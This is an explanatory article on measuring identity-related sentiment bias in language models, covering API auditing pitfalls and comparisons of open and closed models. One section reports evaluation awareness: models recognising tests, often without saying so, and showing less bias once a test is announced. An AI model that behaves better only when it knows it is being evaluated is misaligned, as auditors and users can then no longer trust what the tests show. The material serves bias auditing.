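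A second experiment isolated the sentences responsible. The researchers repeated the training on seven versions of the tweets, using only the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). One version was complete, and the other six lacked half or all of the positive sentences about "we", the negative sentences about "they", or both.

Removing half of either kind reduced the gaps only slightly, and removing all of one kind reduced them further. Removing all of both kinds brought the gaps to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, and the gap in positive sentences almost disappeared.

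Removing half had a surprisingly small effect. Taking out half of the positive sentences about "we" halves the odds that a remaining sentence about "we" is positive, so a model that matched its data would have shown a much smaller gap. One possible reason is that the filter missed some sentences, since it relied on VADER and a list of pronouns, while a different classifier scored the output. Another is that the model also learned partisan hostility from the rest of the tweets.

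This experiment is good evidence that the sentiment of particular sentences affects the gap, because the model and training method stayed the same while the data changed. A version with the same number of randomly chosen sentences removed would have ruled out an effect of having less data. The filtered data still contained negative sentences about "we" and positive ones about "they", which push the model in the opposite direction and may explain why some gaps fell below their original level.

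The causal result applies to one small base model and to sentences added after pretraining. It doesn't show that similar sentences caused the gaps GPT-2 already had, or that filtering would work as well for a large chat model. Testing what caused the existing gaps would require pretraining the same model twice, once on the original text and once on the filtered text, which Hu and colleagues considered too expensive.

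## Testing closed models through an API

Probing, patching and searching the training text all require files that the developers of closed models don't release. With Claude, GPT or Gemini, an outside researcher can only send text to an API and read the replies. The model behind the API may change during a test, hidden instructions may shape its answers, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Each of these can distort the measured sentiment gap.

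### Models that change during a test

Providers often offer dated versions of a model. They can change the software, the numerical precision or the hidden instructions behind a dated version without changing its name, though researchers assume that it stays the same.

If a researcher collects every answer about group A on Monday and every answer about group B on Thursday, and an update on Wednesday raises the sentiment of all answers by 0.05, the results will show a gap of 0.05 in favor of group B even if the model treats the groups identically. Shuffling the counterfactual pairs and sending the two prompts in each pair back to back prevents this without extra queries, because an update then affects both groups equally.

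Researchers comparing this month's results with last month's need to know whether the model changed. Repeating a fixed set of control prompts can show this, which random order can't, but sentiment varies between generated answers, so small shifts are hard to detect. If the sentiment of single answers has a standard deviation of 0.38, as in the earlier example with "teacher", "thief" and "hero", a researcher needs about 900 answers per run for an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.05.

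#### Tracking log probabilities

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) present a much cheaper check for APIs that return log probabilities. They send the prompt "x", request one output token, and save the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat this several times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from one of the lists, they give it the lowest value on that list.

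Identical requests return slightly different log probabilities, because the results depend on which other requests the server is processing and which chips it uses. The researchers therefore average each token's values within each period. If $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$, and $n$ is the number of different tokens, the test statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

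For example, if one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.20 to −1.00, $S$ is (0.12 + 0.20)/2, or 0.16. To get a p-value, the researchers shuffle the requests between the two periods many times and count how often $S$ is at least as large as the value from the unshuffled data.

They tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models. Some copies had extra training, some had lost part of their weights, and others had random noise in their weights. The table compares the method with two alternatives by AUC. This is the chance that a method scores a comparison between the original and an altered copy higher than a comparison of the original with itself, so guessing would give 0.5.

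| Method | What it compares | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the two most accurate methods overlap, so the difference in cost is clearer than the difference in overall accuracy. But log probability tracking was much better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one in 1,000 of a model's weights, while the algebra questions worked reliably only when one in 16 was removed, and model equality testing only when half were. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights very little.

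#### How often real endpoints changed

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each is one model served by one provider) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

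Endpoints changed an average of 0.86 times per year. At this rate, an endpoint has a 6 percent chance of changing during a four-week test and a 58 percent chance within a year. The strict threshold probably missed smaller changes, so the true figures may be higher.

The average may not apply to the best-known closed models, because 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

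The method detects that something changed but not what, and the change may not have affected the sentiment gap. Researchers can use the method to decide when to rerun the bias test. The hourly check costs so little that there is no good reason to skip it if the API supports it.

### A different model from the one named

A provider can also serve a different model from the one it names. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain that providers have a financial motive to substitute a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores its weights with less precision, because both are cheaper to run. They tested how well customers could detect such substitutions but did not measure how common they are.

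Asking a model what it is doesn't help much in identifying it. In tests, the models' answers usually included their family and developer, but gave the correct size or precision less than 5 percent of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changed the answer to a different model.

The style of the text doesn't reliably show which version of a model produced it either. Classifiers in earlier research could tell different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy, and larger from smaller versions with about 80 percent. But when Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantized versions, accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.7 percent, no better than guessing.

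A change that is unnoticeable in ordinary text might still affect a sentiment gap of 0.02. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) combines 13 datasets to measure such effects, and researchers can use the same approach with their own templates. For an open-weight model, the best check is to download the official weights, run the same prompts locally and compare the log probabilities or answers with those from the API. Nobody outside the developer has a reference copy of a closed model, so researchers can only request a dated version, save the model name that the API returns with each answer, and buy access from the developer instead of a reseller.

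Model substitution distorts a bias test most when it depends on the prompt. If a provider sends prompts about religion to a more cautious model, for example, a comparison of "the Muslim neighbor" with "the neighbor" is partly a comparison of two models. Randomizing the order of the prompts doesn't help, because the identity term triggers the switch. A difference between groups in the returned model name, response time or answer style is a warning sign.

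### Hidden instructions and filters

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a provider or developer puts before the user's message. Researchers who use the API usually write their own or leave it out, while consumer products such as ChatGPT have long ones. This difference can greatly affect a model's behaviour. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied how models' moral preferences distort their numerical estimates. Adding the published system prompt of Claude's consumer app reduced the distortion by more than half in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

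That study didn't measure identity bias, but it shows that API results don't necessarily apply to the app. If the provider publishes its system prompt, the researcher can run the same templates with and without it. The researcher should also record the prompt's date, because the provider can change the prompt without changing the model. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt.

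Filters are harder to study. A filter may block a prompt before it reaches the model or stop an answer partway through. Typical signs of filtering are identically worded refusals, answers that end mid-sentence, and a code in the API's response that gives a safety reason for stopping. If these signs are more common for one group, the researcher should report the difference separately, as with other refusals.

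The best way to isolate a filter's effect is to turn it off, but ordinary customers usually can't. OpenAI gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and what OpenAI called a "railfree" version. METR used this access for a test of software tasks, but a researcher with the same access could run every counterfactual pair through both versions and attribute any change in the gap to the safeguards.

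### Missing log probabilities

Many APIs don't return log probabilities. The table shows what Cai and colleagues found in March 2025.

| Log probabilities returned | Providers |
|---|---|
| 20 likeliest tokens | OpenAI, DeepSeek |
| 5 likeliest tokens | Google Vertex AI, Hugging Face, Anyscale |
| One token | Cohere, Together.ai |
| None | Anthropic, Mistral, AWS Bedrock, Nebius |

Later in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23 percent) returned log probabilities. These included all of xAI's available models, several of OpenAI's, and many open-weight models.

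Such lists go out of date quickly. Nebius returned no log probabilities in March 2025, but later that year Chauvin and colleagues were using log probabilities to monitor 36 Nebius endpoints. Access can also depend on the route. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models when they came through OpenRouter, but still accepted them through its own API. More recently, Wongso and colleagues obtained probabilities from GPT-6 Luna, which is newer than both surveys. The only dependable check is to send one request to the exact model, using the same route and settings as the test.

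A short list of tokens can be enough for a sentiment test. If the 20 listed tokens cover 97 percent of the probability for each group and sentiment runs from −1 to 1, the missing tokens can move each group's expected score by at most 0.03 in either direction. The measured gap between two groups could therefore be off by up to 0.06, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.20 but too large to detect one of 0.02.

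### Unknown training data and familiar test items

Researchers can't trace a closed model's sentiment gap to its source without the training text. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that even access to the data wouldn't be enough, because developers can train many different models on the same data. A related open model with published data can suggest an explanation, but it remains a hypothesis for the closed model.

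Hidden training data also makes it hard to know whether the model has already seen the test. Most bias test sets are public, as are the papers explaining what they measure. Memorized answers inflate a model's score on a knowledge test, but in a sentiment test the risk is that the model has learned to give bland answers to well-known templates while treating the groups differently elsewhere. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know what a test contains can adjust a model's behavior on those cases without fixing the underlying problem.

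A model may have seen a test set before if it can complete an item word for word from its first half. This is weak evidence when items are built from templates, because "The conversation with my sister was" has only so many likely endings. A stronger test is whether the model assigns a higher probability to the items in their published order than in a shuffled order, which it should not do if it has never seen the test set. But this requires an API that returns probabilities for text supplied by the user, which few closed models offer.

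The most practical check is to write new templates about the same situations and compare the gaps. If the gap is 0.01 on the published templates and 0.05 on the new ones, the model's familiarity with the published set may be the cause. Different wording can also produce this difference, so the researcher should run both sets on an older model released before the published set. If the older model has similar gaps on both sets, wording is a less likely explanation. Keeping some of the new templates private preserves them for later tests.

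### When the model recognizes a test

A model can also detect that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the test. This ability, called evaluation awareness, matters if the model then behaves differently.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions and chats. The researchers asked 12 models questions such as whether each transcript came from a benchmark or a real product. The AUC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest one did best.

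The transcripts included a few from two tests of social bias, but the paper doesn't report separate results for them. The models also answered a direct question, so the results show how well they can identify a test when asked, not how often they check for one unprompted. In a separate experiment, six models labelled real conversations as tests about half the time.

Researchers can use the same method on their own prompts. They mix the templates with genuine user messages, ask the model in a separate conversation which ones are tests, and calculate the AUC. A value near 0.5 would mean that the model does no better than chance at telling the templates from genuine messages. The model would probably classify "The gay neighbor is seen as a ___", with an instruction to answer in one word, as a test.

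#### Silence is weak evidence

Reading a model's answers for remarks such as "this looks like a test" isn't enough to tell whether it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) fitted probes to six open-weight models. In every model, the probe on the best layer distinguished test prompts from real user messages with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's scores barely correlated with what the models wrote.

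The probes may partly have detected differences in style, since benchmark questions are written differently from chat messages. Still, a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. This is harder to check in closed models because their APIs often return only a summary of the reasoning. Betley and colleagues found signs of test awareness in 5.1 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts but in only 2.6 percent of the summaries.

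#### What happened when researchers announced the test

Betley and colleagues also tested whether awareness changes behavior. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet, in which an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and one below it would send money to a bad cause, or the reverse. The threshold was the model's median answer when there was no bet, so an unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. If $p$ is the share of estimates on the good side, the bias is

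$$2(p - 0.5)$$

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means that roughly 90 percent of their estimates favored the good cause.

The researchers then added a sentence before the question to say that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behavior. This reduced the bias in almost every model they tried. The bias fell almost to zero in Claude Opus 4.7 and became negative in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

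This was a bias towards morally good outcomes, not towards or against an identity group. An explicit announcement is also a stronger cue than a suspicion, and it may have acted as an instruction to be careful. The study therefore doesn't show that templates hide sentiment bias, but it makes the possibility worth testing. Social bias is a familiar subject for AI developers, and a bare sentence about a "bisexual neighbor" looks more like a test than a question about giraffes does.

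If the researcher adds the announcement only to templates, the results will be hard to interpret. If it makes no difference, the model might behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it might already have recognized the templates as a test. The researcher therefore also needs realistic requests, such as one for a reference letter for an employee whose identity varies. The table shows made-up sentiment gaps that would suggest a problem.

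| Prompts | No announcement | With announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Realistic requests | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Here, the model treats the groups almost equally when the test is obvious or announced. If the gap for realistic requests had stayed at 0.05 after the announcement, the difference between the rows would more likely come from the task.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) presents a way to find a model's awareness of being tested and increase or decrease it. This requires access to the model's weights, which an ordinary API doesn't provide, so realistic prompts are the best protection against test awareness in closed models.

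### Whether querying a model is enough

These problems are relevant to a disagreement about how much access an auditor needs. Casper and colleagues argue that querying alone is not enough, because an auditor can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and the choice of inputs affects the result. They add that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

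Cen and Alur argue that auditors need, at minimum, to be able to query a model. An auditor who sees only the training data, the training method or the model's design can't be sure how the finished system behaves, because each of these is compatible with many different models. The system's answers are direct evidence of how it behaves. Auditors can also use the same queries on any model, and querying doesn't reveal trade secrets.

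The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions and that some audits need more than ordinary queries, such as log probabilities. Casper and colleagues don't deny that queries can prove a problem exists. They differ mainly on how much confidence a good result deserves. Cen and Alur write that audits by query are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". The evidence on evaluation awareness makes that hard to accept for current chat models, at least when the test is easy to recognize.

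Querying a model through an API can show that it wrote more negatively about one group in a particular set of realistic requests, but not that it never does so, or why it does. White-box access helps identify the cause, but it helps less in showing that a model is fair. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to a user's politics. If a classifier couldn't detect the user's politics in the model's activations, that would be strong evidence against pandering. This test doesn't work for explicit identity terms, because any useful model has to represent them.

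Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis serves as a legal presumption. If the model is presumed to treat groups equally, the auditor has to prove a gap, and a small or noisy test favors the provider. The burden shifts to the provider when the presumption is that the gap exceeds 0.02, and a noisy test then counts against it. Both presumptions can be tested with the same access, but the choice between them can decide the outcome of the audit.

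### Who has more access in 2026

Some outside evaluators now have more than ordinary API access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the full text of the models' reasoning. OpenAI again gave METR the model's full reasoning for a later test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

These arrangements don't appear to provide for measuring social bias. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to check claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". METR used its access to the internal models to assess the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' intentions. Someone with that access could easily run a sentiment test, but the evaluator and the company would have to agree to include it.

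The European Commission has a stronger legal basis. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and its preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The Commission could therefore measure sentiment bias in the most capable models if it treated the bias as a systemic risk. That seems unlikely to be its priority, because the code of practice for these models names four other risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

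Laws that do require bias audits may require measurements other than sentiment. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires a yearly audit of automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur explain that the audit must report how often a tool selects or highly scores people of each sex and race. A tool could pass this audit while describing applicants from one group more coldly.

### What to record

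Most sentiment tests of closed models will therefore continue to rely on ordinary API access. Once the provider changes or withdraws a model, nobody can rerun the test on it, so the researcher's records may be the only way to check the result. These records should include the following.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Date and time of every request | Shows which answers came before and after a change |
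| Model name in the request, model name in the response, and provider | Reveals redirected requests and differences between routes |
| System prompt, temperature, length limit and reasoning setting | Lets others repeat the test |
| Complete raw answers, with any log probabilities and stop codes | Allows rescoring with a different scorer |
| Refusals, errors and repeated attempts, by group | Shows whether failures were more common for one group |
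| Control prompts and their answers | Measures drift and random variation |

The reasoning setting is easy to overlook, but it can change the outcome of a fairness test, according to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Betley and colleagues found less bias in Claude models at higher reasoning levels. A default chosen by the provider may change without notice, so it is safer to set the level explicitly.

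Many programs automatically resend failed requests, which can also hide refusals. If a filter randomly blocks 30 percent of requests about one group, allowing three attempts per prompt will get answers to about 97 percent of the prompts, and the refusals will almost disappear from the data. The program should save every attempt.

The control prompts should include some of the counterfactual pairs, repeated at the beginning, middle and end of the test, and some prompts with no identity term. If sentiment shifts equally for all of them, the model's general tone has probably changed. If it shifts only for prompts that name a group, the provider may have changed how the model handles identity, and the researcher should report the results before and after the shift separately.

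## Comparing results across model types and access levels

Researchers often sort models into masked, open-weight and closed types and report which type has the smallest sentiment gaps. In QueerGen, Sosto and colleagues gave the same sentences to all three types and measured sentiment, which makes the study a good starting point for comparison.

### Sentiment in QueerGen's 14 models

The comparison covers four masked models, six open-weight autoregressive models and four closed ones. Average sentiment was mostly negative in the masked models' completions and slightly positive in those of the other two types. For each model, the table ranks the three kinds of subject by average sentiment and gives one F statistic for sentiment and another for negative regard. F compares the differences between the three averages with the variation within each kind of subject, and values above about 3.0 are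 significant at the 5 percent level.

| Group | Model | Average sentiment, highest first | F, sentiment | F, negative regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | BERT Base | Unmarked, non-queer, queer | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Masked | BERT Large | Non-queer, unmarked, queer | 4.7 | 14.5 |
| Masked | RoBERTa Base | Non-queer, unmarked, queer | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Masked | RoBERTa Large | Non-queer, unmarked, queer | 6.1 | 9.8 |
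| Open | Llama 3 8B | Non-queer, queer, unmarked | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| Open | Llama 3 70B | Unmarked, non-queer, queer | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Open | Gemma 3 4B | Non-queer, queer, unmarked | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| Open | Gemma 3 27B | Non-queer, unmarked, queer | 4.3 | 9.1 |
| Open | DeepSeek R1 8B | Non-queer, unmarked, queer | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| Open | DeepSeek R1 671B | Non-queer, unmarked, queer | 20.4 | 23.7 |
| Closed | GPT-4o Mini | Queer highest | 3.2 | 16.4 |
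| Closed | GPT-4o | Unmarked, non-queer, queer | 4.6 | 36.8 |
| Closed | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Non-queer, queer, unmarked | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| Closed | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Non-queer, queer, unmarked | 8.0 | 39.5 |

Queer subjects had the lowest average in all four masked models, four of the six open autoregressive models and one of the four closed models. This supports the paper's conclusion that masked models treat queer subjects worst.

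The model types look more alike if we leave out the unmarked subjects. Non-queer subjects scored higher than queer ones in 13 of the 14 models, all except GPT-4o Mini. The closed models differ from the masked ones mainly in where unmarked subjects rank. But each unmarked average comes from only 100 completions, and VADER scores most of those as zero, so a few words could change the ranking.

The 13-out-of-14 result is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the models shared the same prompts and scorer. For example, one of the ten non-queer terms is "LGBT+ ally", which describes a supportive attitude and may lead any model to produce positive words.

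### Regard and toxicity

Unmarked subjects had the highest positive regard in 11 of the 14 models and the lowest negative regard in 10. This could be partly because "xyz" replaced identity terms during scoring, while the unmarked sentences had no such placeholder.

In masked models, queer subjects generally received the most negative and least positive regard. The exceptions were RoBERTa Base, where non-queer subjects received the most negative regard, and BERT Base, where queer subjects received both the most negative and the most positive.

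The open autoregressive models were usually most negative about non-queer subjects. Llama 3 8B was the clearest exception, with the most positive and least negative regard for them.

Among the closed models, the smaller GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite showed the most negative regard for non-queer subjects and the least for queer subjects. The larger GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the opposite pattern. Averaging the results of all four would hide this difference.

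Toxicity scores were higher for marked subjects in the masked models, and the differences between subjects were significant in all four. Closed models tended to be more toxic about unmarked subjects, which is why the paper describes these models as redistributing harm. But the differences were significant in only two of the four closed models, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### How a "balanced" model can fail the variance test

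Sosto and colleagues found significant sentiment differences in all four closed models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o had the two highest F values for negative regard in the study. They nevertheless describe sentiment and regard as more balanced in closed models than in the other model groups.

For sentiment, the two findings are compatible. If group $g$ has $n_g$ completions with average $\bar{s}_g$, $\bar{s}$ is the overall average and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within groups, then for three groups

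$$F = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g n_g(\bar{s}_g - \bar{s})^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose queer and non-queer subjects differ by 0.02, unmarked subjects match the overall average, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.12. F is then about 9, the same as if the gap were 0.01 and the standard deviation 0.06. A model that nearly always answers with bland words can therefore fail the test despite a tiny gap, while a masked model that sometimes answers "kill" can pass with a larger one.

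The share of the variation in scores that the kind of subject explains gives a better idea of the size of the effect. With 3,100 completions it is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{2F}{2F + 3097}$$

For sentiment, this is 0.2 to 0.7 percent in the four closed models. DeepSeek R1 671B, an open-weight model, has the highest value, at 1.3 percent.

The description "balanced" is harder to defend for regard. The kind of subject explains 2.3 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's negative regard, but this could still reflect a substantial difference. The regard classifier often gives scores close to 0 or 1, and with such scores an F of about 37 could mean that it rated 20 percent of the sentences about queer subjects as negative and 8 percent of those about non-queer subjects. The classifier was unreliable for some of these terms, so someone would have to read GPT-4o's completions to find out whether those about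 queer subjects were more hostile.

F also depends on which group differs from the others. In the example above, a gap of 0.02 between queer and non-queer subjects was enough for an F of 9. The 100 unmarked completions would have to differ from the rest by about 0.05 to give the same F. The p-values are also approximate, because the test doesn't account for the sentences coming in matched sets, which makes it too cautious, or for how the gap varies from template to template, which makes it too lenient.

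All 14 models are old by the standards of late 2026. Google released BERT in 2018, Meta released RoBERTa in 2019, and the other models date from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI and Google have since released several newer generations, so the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are weak evidence about the models their customers use today.

### Base and tuned models in the "We are" test

Hu and colleagues compared many more models, using the openings "We are" and "They are" instead of identity terms. The preprint covers 56 models. The journal version covers 77, of which 56 received only the opening as a prompt. The other 21, and seven of the 56, received a longer prompt that asked for a sentence. The researchers collected 1,000 usable sentences with each opening from each model.

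Most of the 56 models are base models, but 13 had further training, including the four BLOOMZ models and OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Across all 56, the odds ratio averaged 1.93 for positive "We are" sentences and 2.15 for negative "They are" sentences. Four models showed no significant gap in positive sentences and six showed none in negative ones.

The paper's "93% more likely" refers to odds, as do its ratios for the training corpora. About 47.6 percent of the "We are" sentences and 31.8 percent of the "They are" sentences were positive, so a "We are" sentence was 1.5 times as likely to be positive. The odds are 0.476/0.524 and 0.318/0.682, or 0.91 and 0.47, which gives a ratio of 1.95. Controlling for sentence length and vocabulary lowers this to 1.93. Similarly, 22.0 percent of "They are" sentences and 11.8 percent of "We are" sentences were negative, so a "They are" sentence was 86 percent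 more likely to be negative. The paper's figure of 115 percent also refers to odds.

Odds ratios can even change which model looks worse.

| Model | Negative "They are" sentences | Negative "We are" sentences | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 14.1% | 2.0% | 12.1 points | 7.90 |
| OPT-13B | 36.1% | 21.5% | 14.6 points | 2.00 |

LLaMA-13B is far more hostile to "them" than OPT-13B when measured by odds ratio, but OPT-13B wrote more than twice as many negative "They are" sentences and has a larger gap in percentage points. LLaMA-13B's ratio is high mainly because it hardly ever wrote negative "We are" sentences. The same is true of all the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Gemma models, which the study treats as outliers in hostility. Anyone comparing models should therefore report the percentages along with the ratio.

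#### The effect of the prompt

The 28 models that received the longer prompt had smaller gaps. Most of their odds ratios were below 2, and GPT-4's were 1.04 and 1.00, which means it had almost no gap. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback could reduce the bias that models learn from their pretraining text.

However, the longer prompt also contained a random sentence from a web corpus as context, and the topic of that sentence may affect the tone of the model's output more than "we" or "they" does. Seven models were tested with both prompts, and comparing their outputs shows how much the prompt alone can change the results.

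| Model | Positive "We are", short prompt | Positive "We are", long prompt | Negative "They are", short prompt | Negative "They are", long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 2.61 | 1.29 | 1.89 | 1.59 |
| J2-Jumbo-Instruct | 2.01 | 1.45 | 2.03 | 1.14 |
| Dolly2.0-3B | 2.31 | 1.19 | 2.69 | 1.89 |
| Dolly2.0-7B | 1.80 | 0.98 | 1.70 | 1.43 |
| Dolly2.0-12B | 1.96 | 0.99 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
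| text-bison | 0.96 | 1.54 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.94 | 1.32 | 8.66 | 1.27 |

The positive gap fell in five of the seven models and rose in two. The negative gap fell in five, with the largest drop in Gemma-7B-IT. These changes happened without retraining, so a difference between a base model with the short prompt and a chat model with the long one can't be attributed to training alone.

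*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by giving the same long prompt to ten Chinese models, both base and tuned. All ten had odds ratios above 1. The tuned models Hunyuan and DeepSeek-V3 had ratios of around 1.4 for both gaps, while the base models had larger gaps in negative sentences than in positive ones.

In the base models, the odds of a negative sentence were 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for the feminine form of "they" as for the masculine one. Most tuned models showed no significant difference, but Qwen3-8B had a ratio of about 1.5, higher than in any base model. So tuned models usually had smaller gaps than base models given the same prompt, but the two types weren't doing the same task, because a base model continues the request as text instead of following it.

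Results from controlled prompts may not carry over to conversations. GPT-4 showed almost no gap with the long prompt, but when Hu and colleagues searched a collection of real chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the models' own sentences had ratios of 1.71 and 1.40, respectively. The chats aren't a controlled comparison, because a user who asks for a company slogan will get a positive "We are" sentence even from an unbiased model. But they show that a ratio near 1 in a test doesn't guarantee a similar ratio in real conversations.

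### Recent comparisons that measure something else

Newer studies compare open and closed models more directly, but few of them measure sentiment.

Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, used 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. Six models each chose ten times between a stereotyped version of a post and one with the other group. If a model picks the stereotyped version $X$ times out of $k$, the score is

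$$B = \frac{2\,|X - k/2|}{k}$$

The three open-weight models (LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B) averaged 0.367, and the three closed ones (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) averaged 0.217. Every closed model scored lower than every open one in all 12 combinations of language and type of bias.

This result is less decisive than it looks because the score measures how consistently a model chooses one version, regardless of which. A model that rejects the stereotype in all ten runs gets the maximum score of 1, as does one that always accepts it. Coin flips would average 0.246, and most of the closed models averaged less, which means that their ten answers weren't independent. One possible reason is that the models favor the option in a particular position. If each version comes first in exactly five of the ten runs, a model that always picks the first option will choose each version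 five times and score a perfect 0. Sun also left refusals out of the score and warns that the models differ in size, training data, alignment and serving as well as access.

The small number of models also limits the comparison. If access made no difference, the three closed models would still be the three lowest of the six by chance one time in 20. Repeating the comparison over 12 combinations of language and bias adds little evidence, because the same six models appear in all of them.

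#### Photos of the user

Models that accept images can infer a user's identity from a photo. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's output differs with the user's gender or race, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers attached a photo of the supposed user to unrelated requests, such as one for a story about an imaginary person. They compared the traits of story characters, the difficulty of explanations and the accuracy of exam answers.

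| Task | Average of 16 open models | Average of 4 closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a story | 29.29 | 18.99 |
| Explaining a term | 4.71 | 4.49 |
| Answering exam questions | 1.66 | 0.90 |

(The exam average leaves out three of the open models, whose answers were close to guessing.)

Closed models show less bias on average, but the two groups overlap. In stories, GPT-4o had a gender score of 26.29, higher than the open models LLaVA-OneVision-7B (21.41) and Gemma3-27B (21.64). In explanations, three open models with gender scores above 10 raise the open-model average, but the median gender score was lower for open models (3.2) than for closed ones (4.3).

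Scores on different tasks were only weakly correlated (−0.11 to 0.21), so a model with a low score on one task often had a high score on another. Like a Wasserstein distance, the scores show the size of a difference but not its direction. Random variation also raises them, which matters most for the small differences found in explanations.

Hirota and colleagues found that neither model size nor general ability consistently explained the overall gap, and that Gemma3 often showed more bias than models whose developers reported no safety training. They suggest that closed models may do better because their developers keep monitoring and updating them after release. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Testing it directly would mean following several models through successive updates.

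The new requests were unrelated to the person in the photo, partly to avoid refusals. On four older tests that asked about the person, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81 to 100 percent of prompts and GPT-5 refused 49 to 97 percent. Three open models refused between 35 and 94 percent, so frequent refusals aren't unique to closed models. No model refused the new requests. A comparison based on the older tests would mostly have reflected the prompts that each model answered, which were often few.

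#### Police dispatch

The access groups matter less in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 11 models to assign one of five priority levels to emergency calls that differed only in a detail such as a suspect's race. The models included closed ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and open-weight ones such as Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers reached all of them through the same service, OpenRouter, which removes one difference that affects most comparisons.

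Bias appeared mainly in calls where the seriousness of the incident was unclear. Gender bias was much larger in Mandarin than in English, while race bias was larger in English. In several scenarios, the identity detail changed the call's priority in the opposite direction from what a stereotype would suggest. A ranking of the models could therefore depend on the calls and language used in the test.

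These results measure decisions about urgency, so they don't show whether the models described anyone more negatively. Each result comes from 30 runs at temperature 0, which used ten different pairs of opening and closing phrases three times each. Repeating a prompt at that setting usually produces the same answer, so the 30 runs provide less evidence than 30 different prompts would.

### Why "closed" is not a cause

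Publishing a model's weights lets more people inspect the model but does not change how it computes its answers, which depend on its weights, its settings and the text it receives. If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, anyone who ran them with the same input and software would get essentially the same sentiment gap as before.

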